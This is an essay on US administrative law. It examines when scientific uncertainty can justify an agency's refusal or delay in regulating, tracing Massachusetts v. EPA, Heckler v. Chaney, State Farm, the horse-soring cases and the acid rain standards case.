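# Whether Scientific Uncertainty Can Excuse an Agency's Refusal to Regulate

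## How an agency can decline to regulate

Federal agencies in the United States, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write the detailed rules that put most federal statutes into effect. They also decline to write many rules, often giving unsettled science as a reason. Under American law, that reason is only sometimes sufficient. In the best-known case rejecting it, *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA could not avoid a judgment its statute called for by citing residual uncertainty, meaning doubt that remains although there is enough evidence for a reasoned judgment. Similar arguments come up over workplace dusts, rare animals and car safety, and may well come up over artificial intelligence.

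Whether the excuse works depends mostly on the wording of the statute and on what exactly the agency has refused to do.

### "May" and "shall"

An agency can issue rules only within the power that Congress delegates to it by statute, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2020). In the Horse Protection Act of 1970, for instance, Congress banned the showing and sale of horses that trainers had deliberately hurt to improve their gait. The Act authorized the Secretary of Agriculture in broad terms to make rules, and the Secretary used that power to decide which devices to forbid.

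How much choice an agency has usually depends on whether Congress wrote "may" or "shall". "May" permits an agency to act without requiring it to. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) describes a suit by conservationists who wanted federal protection for river herring and shad. They lost because the statute provides only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" write a fishery plan when the regional council fails to produce one. "Shall" normally creates a nondiscretionary duty, meaning a specific act that the statute requires the agency to perform.

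The verb in a statute usually indicates what an agency must do, but judges also read the rest of the statute. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began to review its environmental procedures for offshore drilling, then took no further action for more than six years. The statute provided that agencies "shall continue to review" such procedures, and a court held that this required the department to review them but not to finish the review. The Congressional Research Service recounts another case, in which a federal appeals court found that the EPA had an ongoing duty to update its standards for lead dust in homes, partly because of a provision that the rules "may be amended from time to time as necessary". The court read those words alongside Congress's stated aim of eliminating lead paint hazards as fast as possible.

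### Four ways of not regulating

Agency inaction covers any way of not regulating, and it takes four forms.

The most obvious way for an agency to decline to regulate is to delay. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had spent almost six years on a rule about workers' exposure to cadmium, a toxic metal, when a court ordered it to finish within months.

An agency can also decline to regulate by denying a petition for rulemaking, a formal request that it issue, amend or repeal a rule. The Department of Agriculture denied such a petition from a horse-welfare group in the 1980s, with results described below.

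An agency can also make a negative finding, in which it reviews the evidence and concludes that no rule is needed. The Fish and Wildlife Service did this when conservationists asked it to move the Utah prairie dog into a more protected category. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Salazar*, federal judge Kollar-Kotelly set the finding aside because the Service had not explained why the loss of much of the animal's historical range didn't suggest that the change might be warranted. The Service also had not considered the threats to the species cumulatively. But the judge upheld its refusal to repeal a 1991 rule that allowed controlled killing and capture of prairie dogs, because the Service had given a rational basis for that refusal.

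Finally, an agency can repeal a rule it already has. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rescinded a requirement that new cars carry airbags or automatic seat belts. Two years later, in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm, the Supreme Court found the agency's reasons inadequate.

How an agency declines to regulate affects what a judge can examine. When an agency repeals a rule, the judge can examine its earlier case for that rule. A negative finding includes the agency's reading of the evidence, and a denied petition includes at least a short statement of reasons, but delay may leave the judge nothing to examine.

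### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the general rules for how federal agencies act and how courts check them. Four of its provisions do most of the work here:

- Section 553(e), which the National Archives reproduces in *Administrative Procedure Act*, gives any "interested person" the right to petition for the issuance, amendment or repeal of a rule.
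- Section 555(e), in the volume of the U.S. Code titled *Government Organization and Employees*, requires prompt notice when an agency denies a petition, with a brief statement of the grounds unless they are obvious or the agency is merely affirming an earlier denial. Its neighbour, section 555(b), tells agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time".
- Section 706(1) of the same volume of the U.S. Code directs courts to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".
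- Section 706(2)(A) directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful.

An agency has to consider a petition and answer it, but it doesn't have to grant it or even hold a hearing. In 2014 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, found that few agencies had official procedures for handling petitions. It advised agencies not to cite tight resources or competing priorities by reflex when they deny one. A petition is still very useful in practice, because the agency must eventually reply and give a reason, and a court can review that reply.

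Section 706(1) lets plaintiffs directly challenge an agency's failure to act, but the Supreme Court has kept it narrow. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. The statute required the Bureau to manage that land so as not to impair its suitability for protection. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, agreed that this goal was mandatory but found that Congress had let the Bureau decide how to meet it. He wrote that a plaintiff can use section 706(1) only where an agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires.

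Even then, a court can order the agency to act but cannot tell it what to do. Scalia's example was a law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue rules on connecting telephone networks. A judge could have ordered the Commission to issue the rules promptly, but could not have dictated their content. A general instruction to keep something safe therefore gives a plaintiff very little basis for a court order, however grave the danger.

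Arbitrary-and-capricious review, under section 706(2)(A), is a check on reasoning. The court asks whether the agency considered the factors the law makes relevant and gave a rational explanation for its choice. It does not ask whether the judge would have chosen the same way. (In any of these suits the plaintiff also needs standing, roughly a concrete injury that a court can remedy.)

### Refusing to enforce and refusing to make a rule

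Courts do not review some refusals. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the FDA, arguing that no one had tested the drugs for executions, that untrained staff would probably administer them, and that death might be neither quick nor painless. They asked the FDA to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA replied that its authority over the matter was unclear and that it would not act even if it had authority, because it generally intervened only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

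An appeals court ruled for the prisoners, but the Supreme Court reversed, relying on the APA's exception for decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". Justice William Rehnquist gave several reasons for presuming that the exception covers decisions not to enforce. An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether its money would do more good elsewhere, and it knows these things better than a judge does. An agency that declines to enforce generally isn't using coercive power over anyone's liberty or property. Its decision also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive branch.

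Congress can rebut the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. Rehnquist contrasted a labor statute, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a complaint about a union election and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause, with the drug law, under which the Secretary of Health and Human Services "is authorized" to investigate. The prisoners pointed out that the drug law also provides that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but the Court did not read that as requiring the prosecution of every violator. It left open whether courts could review a policy so extreme that it amounted to an agency abdicating its responsibilities.

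Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption was a mistake. He would have had courts review refusals to enforce like any other agency action, and defer to the agency when nothing suggested abuse. The line the majority drew has not become much clearer since. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) describes how the Court has called prosecutorial discretion "absolute" but has also indicated that agencies cannot simply disregard their statutory responsibilities.

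*Chaney* concerned enforcement, and the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not deciding the question of refusals to make rules. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to agencies, took up that question in the horse case.

Trainers of Tennessee walking horses sometimes fasten chains around a horse's front legs so that the pain makes it step high, a practice called soring. The Department of Agriculture's rules banned anything that could reasonably be expected to make a horse sore, and specifically banned chains above ten ounces (eight for young horses). The Department had said it would consider a wider ban if soring continued, and it had commissioned a study from Auburn University. The researchers found that ten-ounce chains, which the specific ban did not cover, caused lesions, bleeding and inflammation, while chains of six ounces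 or less did no harm. Officials drafted new rules in 1982 but shelved them to give the industry a chance to regulate itself. In 1984 a senior official admitted an "apparent inconsistency" between the existing rules and both the law and the research, but the Department still held off on new rules.

In *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng* (1987), Judge Williams held that *Chaney* did not bar the case. Agencies refuse to make rules less often than they decide not to enforce, and those refusals are more likely to depend on a point of law, while decisions not to enforce depend mostly on the facts of one incident. The APA also requires an agency to explain publicly why it denied a petition, and a court can review that explanation.

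Williams allowed courts to review such refusals, but said they should overturn one "only in the rarest and most compelling of circumstances". The Department still lost, because its explanation of why the Auburn study changed nothing was two sentences in an affidavit, in which an official said that he had read the materials and believed the current rules were best. Williams sent the matter back for a better explanation or a new rulemaking, but declined to order the rulemaking himself.

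The Department refused again, this time on scientific grounds. It argued that the key part of the study had used only three horses, lacked proper controls, and did not prove that ten-ounce chains would make a horse sore in all circumstances. Judge Gasch (1988), in *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng*, found these objections beside the point. Congress had asked whether a horse "can reasonably be expected to suffer" pain or inflammation, so the Department was demanding more proof than its statute required. He ordered the Department to start a rulemaking.

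The ruling's significance is limited because Gasch was a trial judge and the facts were unusually bad for the Department, which had paid for the study it was now criticizing. Its own official conceded that he had no evidence that more horses would have changed the result. The order also didn't settle the matter. A district court threw out later rules on these devices too, and Judge Mikva wrote the appeals court's opinion when the Secretary appealed.

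The distinction Williams drew has lasted. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted it in 2007, calling review of a refusal to make rules "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". In State Farm, the Court declined to review the repeal of a rule as deferentially as a refusal to make one.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about inaction often run together three things that a statute may treat quite differently:

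1. Must the agency decide whether there is a danger?
2. If it decides, must it find that there is one?
3. If it finds a danger, must it then regulate?

Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act separates the duty to regulate from the judgment that triggers it. The EPA "shall" set standards for any pollutant from new cars that, in the "judgment" of the agency's head, contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The formal judgment that such a danger exists is called an endangerment finding. Once the EPA makes that finding, the word "shall" requires it to regulate, though it keeps some discretion over timing and cost. Whether it must make the finding depends on the evidence, and courts can review its reasoning.

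The statute is less clear about whether the agency must decide at all. Scalia (2007), dissenting in the greenhouse gas case, argued that the statute does not specify the reasons for which the EPA may defer a judgment, so the agency could rely on its own, but the majority disagreed.

The Endangered Species Act explicitly requires a decision when someone petitions to list a species. The Secretary of the Interior "shall make a finding", within 90 days if practicable, on whether the petition contains enough information to suggest that listing may be warranted. But a favorable finding leads at first only to a fuller review. In the herring and shad case, by contrast, proof of overfishing would not have helped the plaintiffs, because the statute used "may" where they needed "shall".

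Scientific doubt is most naturally relevant to the question of whether there is a danger. An agency can weigh the evidence, conclude that it falls short of the statutory standard, and defend that conclusion in court. If the agency instead cites doubt as a reason for not deciding, it never has to commit itself to a view of the evidence. Jacobs, in *The Administrative State's Passive Virtues* (2014), calls these "decisions not to decide" and defends them. An agency that forces a hard question too early may provoke a backlash that leaves it less able to carry out its statute, so Jacobs would rather tolerate a few badly motivated delays than have courts sharply limit restraint. But a cautious agency and a captured one can give the same reason for waiting. Jacobs grants that motives are hard to discern, and wants agencies to be more open about why they are putting a decision off.

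## Massachusetts v. EPA: the duty to make a judgment

In 2003 the EPA responded to a petition about car exhaust by choosing not to decide the issue. On October 20, 1999, the International Center for Technology Assessment and 18 other private organizations, including Greenpeace USA and several solar energy groups, had asked the EPA to limit four greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles, the most important of which was carbon dioxide.

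They relied on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act. Under that section, the EPA "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for new cars once its head, the Administrator, judges that their emissions contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health or welfare. Congress defined "air pollutant" broadly enough to cover any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, and it defined "welfare" to include effects on weather and climate.

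The petitioners expected the EPA to cite scientific uncertainty. The EPA's *Control of Emissions From New Highway Vehicles and Engines* (2003) summarizes their argument that the Act let the Administrator regulate as a precaution, without proof of actual harm, and that uncertainty did not excuse a mandatory duty. More boldly, they also argued that the EPA had in effect already found a danger, through statements on its website and elsewhere, and so only had to write the rules. But by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, as Scalia noted, nobody disputed that the Administrator had made no such finding.

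The EPA's own lawyers, though, shared the petitioners' view of the agency's legal power. Jonathan Cannon, then the EPA's general counsel, had concluded in 1998 that the Act covered carbon dioxide. His successor repeated that opinion to a congressional committee two weeks before the petition arrived.

### Nearly four years to a refusal

The EPA took 15 months to ask for public comment. It then received almost 50,000 comments, most of them short e-mails supporting the petition. In May 2001 the White House, by then under George W. Bush, asked the National Academy of Sciences which parts of climate science were most and least certain. The Academy's working arm, the National Research Council, published its report in response the same year.

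Both sides quoted the report. The Council began by stating that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activities and were causing temperatures to rise. It later cautioned that a causal link between the build-up of these gases and the climate changes of the 20th century "cannot be unequivocally established", because the climate also varies naturally, by an amount that scientists did not know well. The observed warming was large compared with the natural variation in climate models, which suggested a link, but the models might have understated that variation.

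On September 8, 2003, almost four years after the petition, the EPA denied it on two grounds. The first was that the agency had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. A new general counsel, Robert Fabricant, had withdrawn Cannon's opinion eleven days earlier. The agency now argued that Congress knew about climate change and had repeatedly declined to set binding limits, and that an issue with such large economic and political consequences needed a clearer instruction than the Act's general wording. It concluded that greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants."

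The EPA's second ground was that it would not regulate these gases even if it could. It conceded that human activity had raised their concentration in the atmosphere and that temperatures had risen. But it treated the Council's remark about an unequivocal link as decisive. It also listed what a forecaster would need to know: future emissions, how much plants and oceans would absorb, how clouds and ocean currents would respond, and how these changes would affect crops and human health. The Council had described the understanding of how climate affects health as "in its infancy".

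The EPA added several reasons that had little to do with science. Regulating cars alone would be a "piecemeal approach", since cars were only one source among many. Acting unilaterally might weaken American efforts to persuade developing countries to cut their own emissions. The President preferred voluntary programs and more research. Heinzerling (2007), in *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act*, points out that the agency put all of this, the scientific doubts included, under the heading "Different Policy Approach". She also accuses it of quoting the Council selectively. (Heinzerling was the main author of the petitioners' briefs, so she is hardly neutral, but the heading is there.)

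"Unequivocally" sets a very high standard of proof, but section 202(a)(1) requires only that danger may "reasonably" be anticipated. The Department of Agriculture had faced the same problem with its horse study.

### Three judges, three answers

Twelve states, three cities, an American territory and several environmental groups challenged the denial in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Ten other states and several trade associations sided with the EPA. In July 2005 the three judges on the panel each took a different view of the case.

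Randolph (2005), in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, assumed for the sake of argument that the EPA had authority over greenhouse gases and concluded that it could decline to use it. He read the word "judgment" as giving the Administrator considerable discretion, including room for the kind of policy considerations that Congress weighs when it decides whether to legislate. He took this reading from *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 decision about leaded gasoline that the petitioners had cited for the opposite conclusion. He also thought the scientific doubts were real, noting that global temperatures fell between 1946 and 1975 even though carbon dioxide levels rose steadily through the 20th century.

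But Randolph added that the EPA had not relied on uncertainty alone, so he never had to decide whether uncertainty by itself would have been enough.

Judge Sentelle wrote that the court should not hear the case because global warming was "harmful to humanity at large" and the petitioners had not shown an injury particular to themselves. He still joined Randolph's judgment so that the panel would have a majority for some result. Judge Tatel dissented because he thought the Act plainly covered greenhouse gases and the agency's policy reasons fell outside the discretion Congress had given it.

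The EPA had won two to one, although only one judge had endorsed its reasons. The states then asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A majority of the judges declined in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005). Judge Tatel dissented, joined by Judge Rogers.

### The Supreme Court's argument

The Supreme Court heard *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) on November 29, 2006, and reversed the D.C. Circuit by five votes to four on April 2, 2007, seven years and five months after the petition. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Kennedy, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer.

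After finding that Massachusetts had standing, Stevens quickly rejected the claim that the EPA had no authority. He wrote that the definition of "air pollutant" covered "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe", and that bills later Congresses had failed to pass were not evidence of what Congress meant when it wrote section 202(a)(1). The EPA had relied on an earlier case in which the Court refused to let the FDA regulate tobacco. Stevens answered that FDA jurisdiction would have led to a ban on tobacco, whereas the EPA would only limit emissions, and would have to allow time for the technology and consider its cost.

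That left the EPA's fallback position, that regulating would be unwise for now. Stevens's argument against it, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, runs roughly as follows:

1. The "judgment" in section 202(a)(1) is a judgment about one thing, which is whether a pollutant contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare. The word is "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text".
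2. If the Administrator finds such a danger, the EPA must regulate.
3. Once the EPA has answered a petition, its reasons for acting or not acting must conform to the statute.
4. The EPA can therefore avoid further action only by determining that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or by giving a reasonable explanation of why it "cannot or will not" decide whether they do.
5. A preference for waiting, because some doubt remains, does neither of these things. Uncertainty would count only if it were so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgment, and in that case "EPA must say so".

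Stevens called the agency's other reasons a "laundry list". He wrote that the Court had neither the expertise nor the authority to assess them as policy, but that they plainly had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. He added that the President's authority over foreign affairs did not include refusing to carry out domestic law, and that any limit on an administration's freedom to pursue other priorities was part of Congress's design for the Act.

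Stevens replaced the EPA's question, whether it knew enough to make regulating a good idea, with whether "sufficient information exists to make an endangerment finding". An agency can have plenty of doubts and still have enough information to say whether a danger is reasonably foreseeable, just as a doctor can recommend treatment before every test is back. On this view, the Administrator weighs any remaining uncertainty when making the judgment and can't use it as a reason not to make one.

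### What the Court left open

Stevens stated that the Court was not deciding whether the EPA had to make an endangerment finding, so the agency could reexamine the evidence and conclude, with reasons, that there was no danger. The Court also declined to decide whether policy concerns could inform what the EPA did after finding a danger.

The third step also has a condition. Stevens required statutory reasons "once EPA has responded to a petition", but he set no deadline for responding to this petition or any other, and that omission soon mattered a great deal.

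The words "will not" in the fourth step are harder to interpret. They seem to cover an agency that could make the judgment but has a good reason to put it off. Yet Stevens rejected every such reason the EPA had offered, and the only acceptable reason he described was profound uncertainty, which would make an agency unable to judge rather than unwilling.

### Scalia's dissent

Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas and Alito joined Scalia's dissent on the merits, and Roberts wrote separately on standing. Scalia's main point was that nothing in the Clean Air Act obliges the Administrator to make a judgment whenever someone files a petition. Congress knows how to impose such a duty when it wants to, he argued, citing a job-training statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" issue a final determination within 120 days of a complaint that someone had misused funds. The majority could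 point to nothing comparable in the Clean Air Act, he wrote, "because none exists".

Scalia accepted that a judgment, once made, must be about endangerment. But he thought this was beside the point because the EPA had put off making one, and the Act does not list permissible reasons for doing that. He was willing to assume that an agency with no reasonable basis for delay would have to decide at once. But the EPA had given reasons of the kind that executive agencies regularly consider before entering a new field, such as the effect on other government programs and on foreign policy. He thought the agency's reading of "judgment" was the most natural one. At the very least it was reasonable, and under the doctrine of the time courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

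He then argued that the EPA should win even under the majority's own test. If the agency had to declare that the science was too uncertain for a judgment, he said, it had done so "at great length". He quoted the full passage, which included the Council's caution that a link could not be unequivocally established, the many things a forecaster would have to know, and the agency's statement that "substantial scientific uncertainties" limited its ability to assess each of them. "I simply cannot conceive of what else the Court would like EPA to say", he wrote.

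Stevens answered this last point by writing that the EPA had claimed only residual uncertainty. He quoted the agency's conclusion that it did not believe standards would be "effective or appropriate" at the time. The agency was stating a view about what the government ought to do, rather than claiming that the evidence was too poor for anyone to judge.

The majority's argument is stronger than Scalia's. The EPA never wrote that it was unable to form a judgment, and it had conceded much of what a judgment would rest on. It also enthusiastically supported voluntary programs to cut emissions, and as Tatel had remarked in the court below, it presumably would not have done so if it thought the cuts would make no discernible difference. Still, Scalia's complaint has some force, because the passage he quoted describes doubt at every step from emissions to human health, and the majority did not explain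 how much more doubt would have made the uncertainty profound.

Scalia has the stronger argument on whether the EPA had to decide at all. Stevens did not identify any words in section 202(a)(1) that require a decision when a petition comes in. He relied instead on the public's right to petition and on a provision of the Act that lets people challenge a denial in court as arbitrary. A court reviewing an agency's reasons needs a standard to judge them by, and Stevens used the statute. This works well when an agency has given reasons, but it is much less useful against an agency that gives no answer, as the EPA showed over the next two years.

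### The remand

On September 14, 2007, the D.C. Circuit formally threw out the denial in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), and the petition was pending again. At first the EPA moved quickly, assigning several dozen people to the work, and its Administrator, Stephen Johnson, repeatedly promised proposed rules by the end of the year. According to a congressional investigation, whose account the agency did not dispute, the EPA finished a draft endangerment finding on time and sent it to the White House in December 2007, after which the work stopped.

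By February 2008 senior officials were saying they had no specific timeline. In March the EPA announced that it would at some point seek public comment on the consequences of regulating greenhouse gases, a preliminary step that does not commit an agency to any action.

The states returned to court on April 2, 2008, exactly one year after their victory. Glaser (2008), in *Will EPA be Forced to Issue a Climate Change Endangerment Finding*, counts twelve states, with five more in support, along with several cities and environmental groups. They asked for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional court order that compels an official to perform a duty, to require a decision on endangerment within sixty days. In their petition, Massachusetts and its allies argued that the Administrator was again explaining his delay with reasons the Supreme Court had ruled irrelevant.

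On June 26, 2008, in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the same three D.C. Circuit judges who had split in 2005 denied the states' request for an order compelling a decision, without giving reasons. Only Tatel explained his vote. He had sided with the states all along, and he thought several considerations favored them, including that health and welfare were at stake and that the EPA apparently had a draft ready. But he agreed that the court should not yet order a decision. Neither section 202 nor the Supreme Court had set a deadline, and he could find no case in which his court had issued such an order over a delay of a year or less. It had often tolerated much longer delays when the issue was complicated and controversial.

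Tatel also rejected the states' argument that the finding was a simple matter that the EPA could settle separately from the rules. Since at least 1990, the agency had issued its draft findings together with the rules that put them into effect. Nothing in the Supreme Court's decision required it to change that practice, and rules of this size could reasonably take more than a year.

He disagreed with his two colleagues about what to do next. They denied the petition, but he would have kept the case open, required a detailed schedule within thirty days, and had the agency report its progress every four months. Because the EPA had now postponed its decision indefinitely, he suspected that its wish to issue the finding and the rules together might be "simply an excuse to avoid complying with the statute".

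Although the Supreme Court had ruled that the EPA's reasons for refusing were unlawful, the states still could not get a date for the agency's decision. The decision came only after a change of president. In December 2009 the EPA, now under Lisa Jackson, published a finding that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere may reasonably be anticipated to endanger both public health and public welfare, and that new motor vehicles contribute to the problem. The finding came two years and eight months after the Supreme Court's ruling and a little over ten years after the petition.

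### The finding of 2009 and the challenge to it

The EPA treated six greenhouse gases as a single pollutant and concluded that human emissions were "very likely" the root cause of recent warming. It gave three kinds of evidence. First, based on the physics of the climate, the sun and volcanoes alone would probably have cooled the planet over the previous half-century, yet it had warmed. Second, reconstructions of past climate indicated that recent global temperatures were higher than at any time in four centuries. Third, climate models could reproduce the observed warming only when scientists included human emissions.

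The science had advanced since the Council's 2001 report, but the agency was also applying a different standard. In 2003 it went no further than noting that the link was not unequivocal. In 2009 it still did not claim certainty, and some of its evidence, such as estimates of local temperatures back to the year 900, had large margins of error. But it concluded that "very likely" was enough under a statute whose standard is reasonable anticipation.

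The EPA therefore had a duty to regulate, and in May 2010 it issued greenhouse gas standards for cars and light trucks. The standards took effect on January 2, 2011, more than eleven years after the petition.

A large group of companies and states, notably Texas, sued to overturn the finding. They argued that uncertainty, which the EPA had cited in 2003 as a reason not to act, meant the agency could not act. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on June 26, 2012, a D.C. Circuit panel of Judges Sentelle, Rogers and Tatel unanimously rejected the challenge in an unsigned opinion.

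The industry groups disputed little of the evidence itself but argued that too much doubt remained for the EPA to find a danger. The judges replied that the words "may reasonably be anticipated" call for a precautionary, forward-looking judgment. If the EPA had to be certain first, it could never prevent foreseeable dangers from causing harm, as Congress had asked it to do. The judges also reasoned from the Supreme Court's decision that if residual uncertainty had not excused the EPA from acting, it could hardly prevent the EPA from acting. They found that the challengers had shown "no more than" residual uncertainty.

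Texas made a different version of the argument, objecting that the EPA had not specified the concentration of greenhouse gases, or the amount of climate change, at which danger begins. The judges answered that the Act requires no such number. Danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so the EPA may act on a small risk of great harm or a large risk of lesser harm.

The challengers also objected that the EPA had handed its judgment over to outsiders by relying on summary reports from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The judges called this argument "little more than a semantic trick". The EPA had assessed how those bodies worked and used their reports as evidence, and it was "not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it faced a scientific question. Some states had asked the agency to reconsider after the release of internal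 e-mails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and after critics found mistakes in one of the Panel's reports. The judges counted two real mistakes, about how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and how fast Himalayan glaciers are shrinking, and the EPA had relied on neither.

Finally, the companies wanted the EPA to weigh the consequences of regulating before it found a danger. Their worry was serious, because under the EPA's long-standing reading of the Act, limits on car emissions would automatically trigger permit requirements for factories and other large sources. Greenhouse gases are emitted in such large quantities that those requirements could also reach hundreds of thousands of small sources. The judges held that this had no bearing on whether a danger existed. In 2007 the Supreme Court had refused to let the EPA use policy reasons to avoid the scientific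 question, and the companies could not require the EPA to do so.

The judges gave the EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific matters and asked only whether it had considered the evidence rationally. They did not decide that the evidence compelled the finding, so in principle another Administrator with a different record might have reached the opposite conclusion and survived the same review. At one point, however, the judges wrote as though the EPA could have avoided regulating only by showing profound uncertainty. That is stricter than what Stevens wrote, since he also allowed for a reasoned finding that the gases did not contribute to climate change.

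The full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2012, as the Environmental Defense Fund reported in *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Affirms Its Decision* (2012). Two years later, in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the Supreme Court cut back the permit requirements for factories and power plants but left the finding in place. The EPA repealed the finding in 2026.

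## When uncertainty is too great to judge

*Massachusetts v. EPA* lets an agency decline to regulate when scientific uncertainty is profound, but it does not say how much uncertainty counts as profound. The best guide is how judges have treated particular gaps in knowledge in cases about seat belts, acid rain, cell phones and workplace chemicals. Some of these cases do not use the word "profound", and the earliest was decided 24 years before *Massachusetts*.

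The results in these cases depend less on the amount of uncertainty than on what the statute required the agency to judge and whether the agency explained why uncertainty kept it from making that judgment.

### Seat belts that people could detach

In 1977 federal officials ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic seat belts, both of which protect people who don't buckle up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year, assuming that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981, however, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and most of those belts would be easy to detach and leave detached.

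Nobody knew how many drivers would leave detachable automatic seat belts attached. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. Requiring automatic restraints in cars would cost about $1 billion, so the agency repealed the requirement.

The agency had surveys in which drivers of cars with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as other drivers used manual ones. But many of the cars with automatic belts would not start until the belt was fastened, and their buyers were not typical. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted the agency's doubts about the surveys but still found the repeal arbitrary.

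Justice Byron White agreed with the carmakers that an agency may revoke a safety standard, or decline to issue one, because of serious uncertainty about whether it will work. But he did not accept their argument that "substantial uncertainty" is enough by itself to justify a repeal. The record has to support the uncertainty, and the agency has to explain it rather than merely recite the phrase. White wrote that the agency should generally also explain why it is repealing a rule before looking for more evidence.

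The agency's explanation overlooked a difference between manual and automatic belts. A driver has to buckle a manual belt on every trip, but a detached automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. The agency's own studies had found that inertia was an important reason people didn't wear belts, but inertia would encourage the use of automatic ones. Between 20 and 50 percent of drivers already wore belts some of the time, so there were grounds to expect a substantial rise in use among them. White ruled that the agency had to consider this point, without ruling that use would rise.

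Four of the nine justices disagreed with this part of the decision. Justice Rehnquist wrote for them that the agency's explanation was adequate, although "by no means a model". All nine faulted the agency for never discussing a requirement for airbags alone, even though it still believed that airbags worked. A new version of the standard followed in 1984, according to a later Justice Department brief.

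*State Farm* is a demanding precedent partly because it concerned the repeal of a rule, not a refusal to make one. The doubt was also about the remedy, since everyone agreed that car crashes were dangerous and that seat belts saved lives. In another brief, the Justice Department cited the decision to argue that uncertainty can be reason enough not to put a safety standard into effect. That is a fair reading if one adds White's conditions.

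### Acid rain and the missing measurements

The best precedent for a cautious agency is the D.C. Circuit's *Center for Biological Diversity v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), which the EPA won even though it admitted that its existing standards were inadequate.

The standards dated from 1971 and limited nitrogen and sulfur oxides in the air. They were "secondary" standards, which protect public welfare (crops, wildlife, soil and so on) rather than health. They protected plants from direct contact with the gases but did not address acid rain, which forms when the gases react in the air and fall, wet or dry, onto land and water. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review such standards every five years and revise them "as may be appropriate". Each must be "requisite" to protect the public welfare, which the Supreme Court has read as neither stricter nor looser than necessary.

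Acid rain makes that kind of precision difficult. It can leave sensitive lakes in the Adirondacks uninhabitable for some fish, while the limestone streams of Pennsylvania's Cumberland Valley quickly neutralize it. The EPA therefore divided the country into 84 regions and devised a formula, the Aquatic Acidification Index, to relate pollution in the air to the harm it would probably do to the waters of each region. The agency thought the formula was sound in concept, but it lacked good numbers to put into it:

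- Dry deposits may make up 20 to 60 percent of the total, but the technology to measure them efficiently did not exist.
- The national monitors for nitrogen oxides stood in places that did not represent the sensitive waters.
- Field measurements of ammonia, most of which comes from farms, were extremely limited.
- Data on how much acid the waters could neutralize were sparse in the western mountains, and some samples elsewhere were small.

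The EPA concluded in 2012 that it had "no reasoned way to choose" the values for a national standard. It postponed the standard and started a field program to collect the data.

Judge Randolph, who had also sided with the EPA in the 2005 greenhouse gas case, wrote for a unanimous panel. He reasoned that if the EPA could not tell whether a standard was requisite, issuing one would have been arbitrary, and that it was "ridiculous" to suppose the Act required the agency to violate the Act. The challengers replied that the Act is precautionary and that the EPA had left in place standards it knew to be inadequate.

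Randolph gave two answers. First, the EPA had done more than leave the existing standards in place, because it had identified the gaps in its data and begun a program to fill them. Second, although the Act sometimes requires action despite doubt, "at some point, action infected by enough uncertainty cannot be called reasoned." He found that the EPA had explained at length why its uncertainty was "unusually profound", and he held that this satisfied *Massachusetts*.

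The EPA had a good case. Its independent scientific advisers had also wanted a more rigorous evaluation of the models. A separate program that Congress created in 1990 was already reducing acid rain, and average sulfur dioxide concentrations had fallen 78 percent since 1980, so waiting was less risky than it might have been. But Randolph gave almost no guidance on how much uncertainty is enough. He left that to the EPA, and he deferred to its judgment where its scientific analysis conflicted with the challengers' critique.

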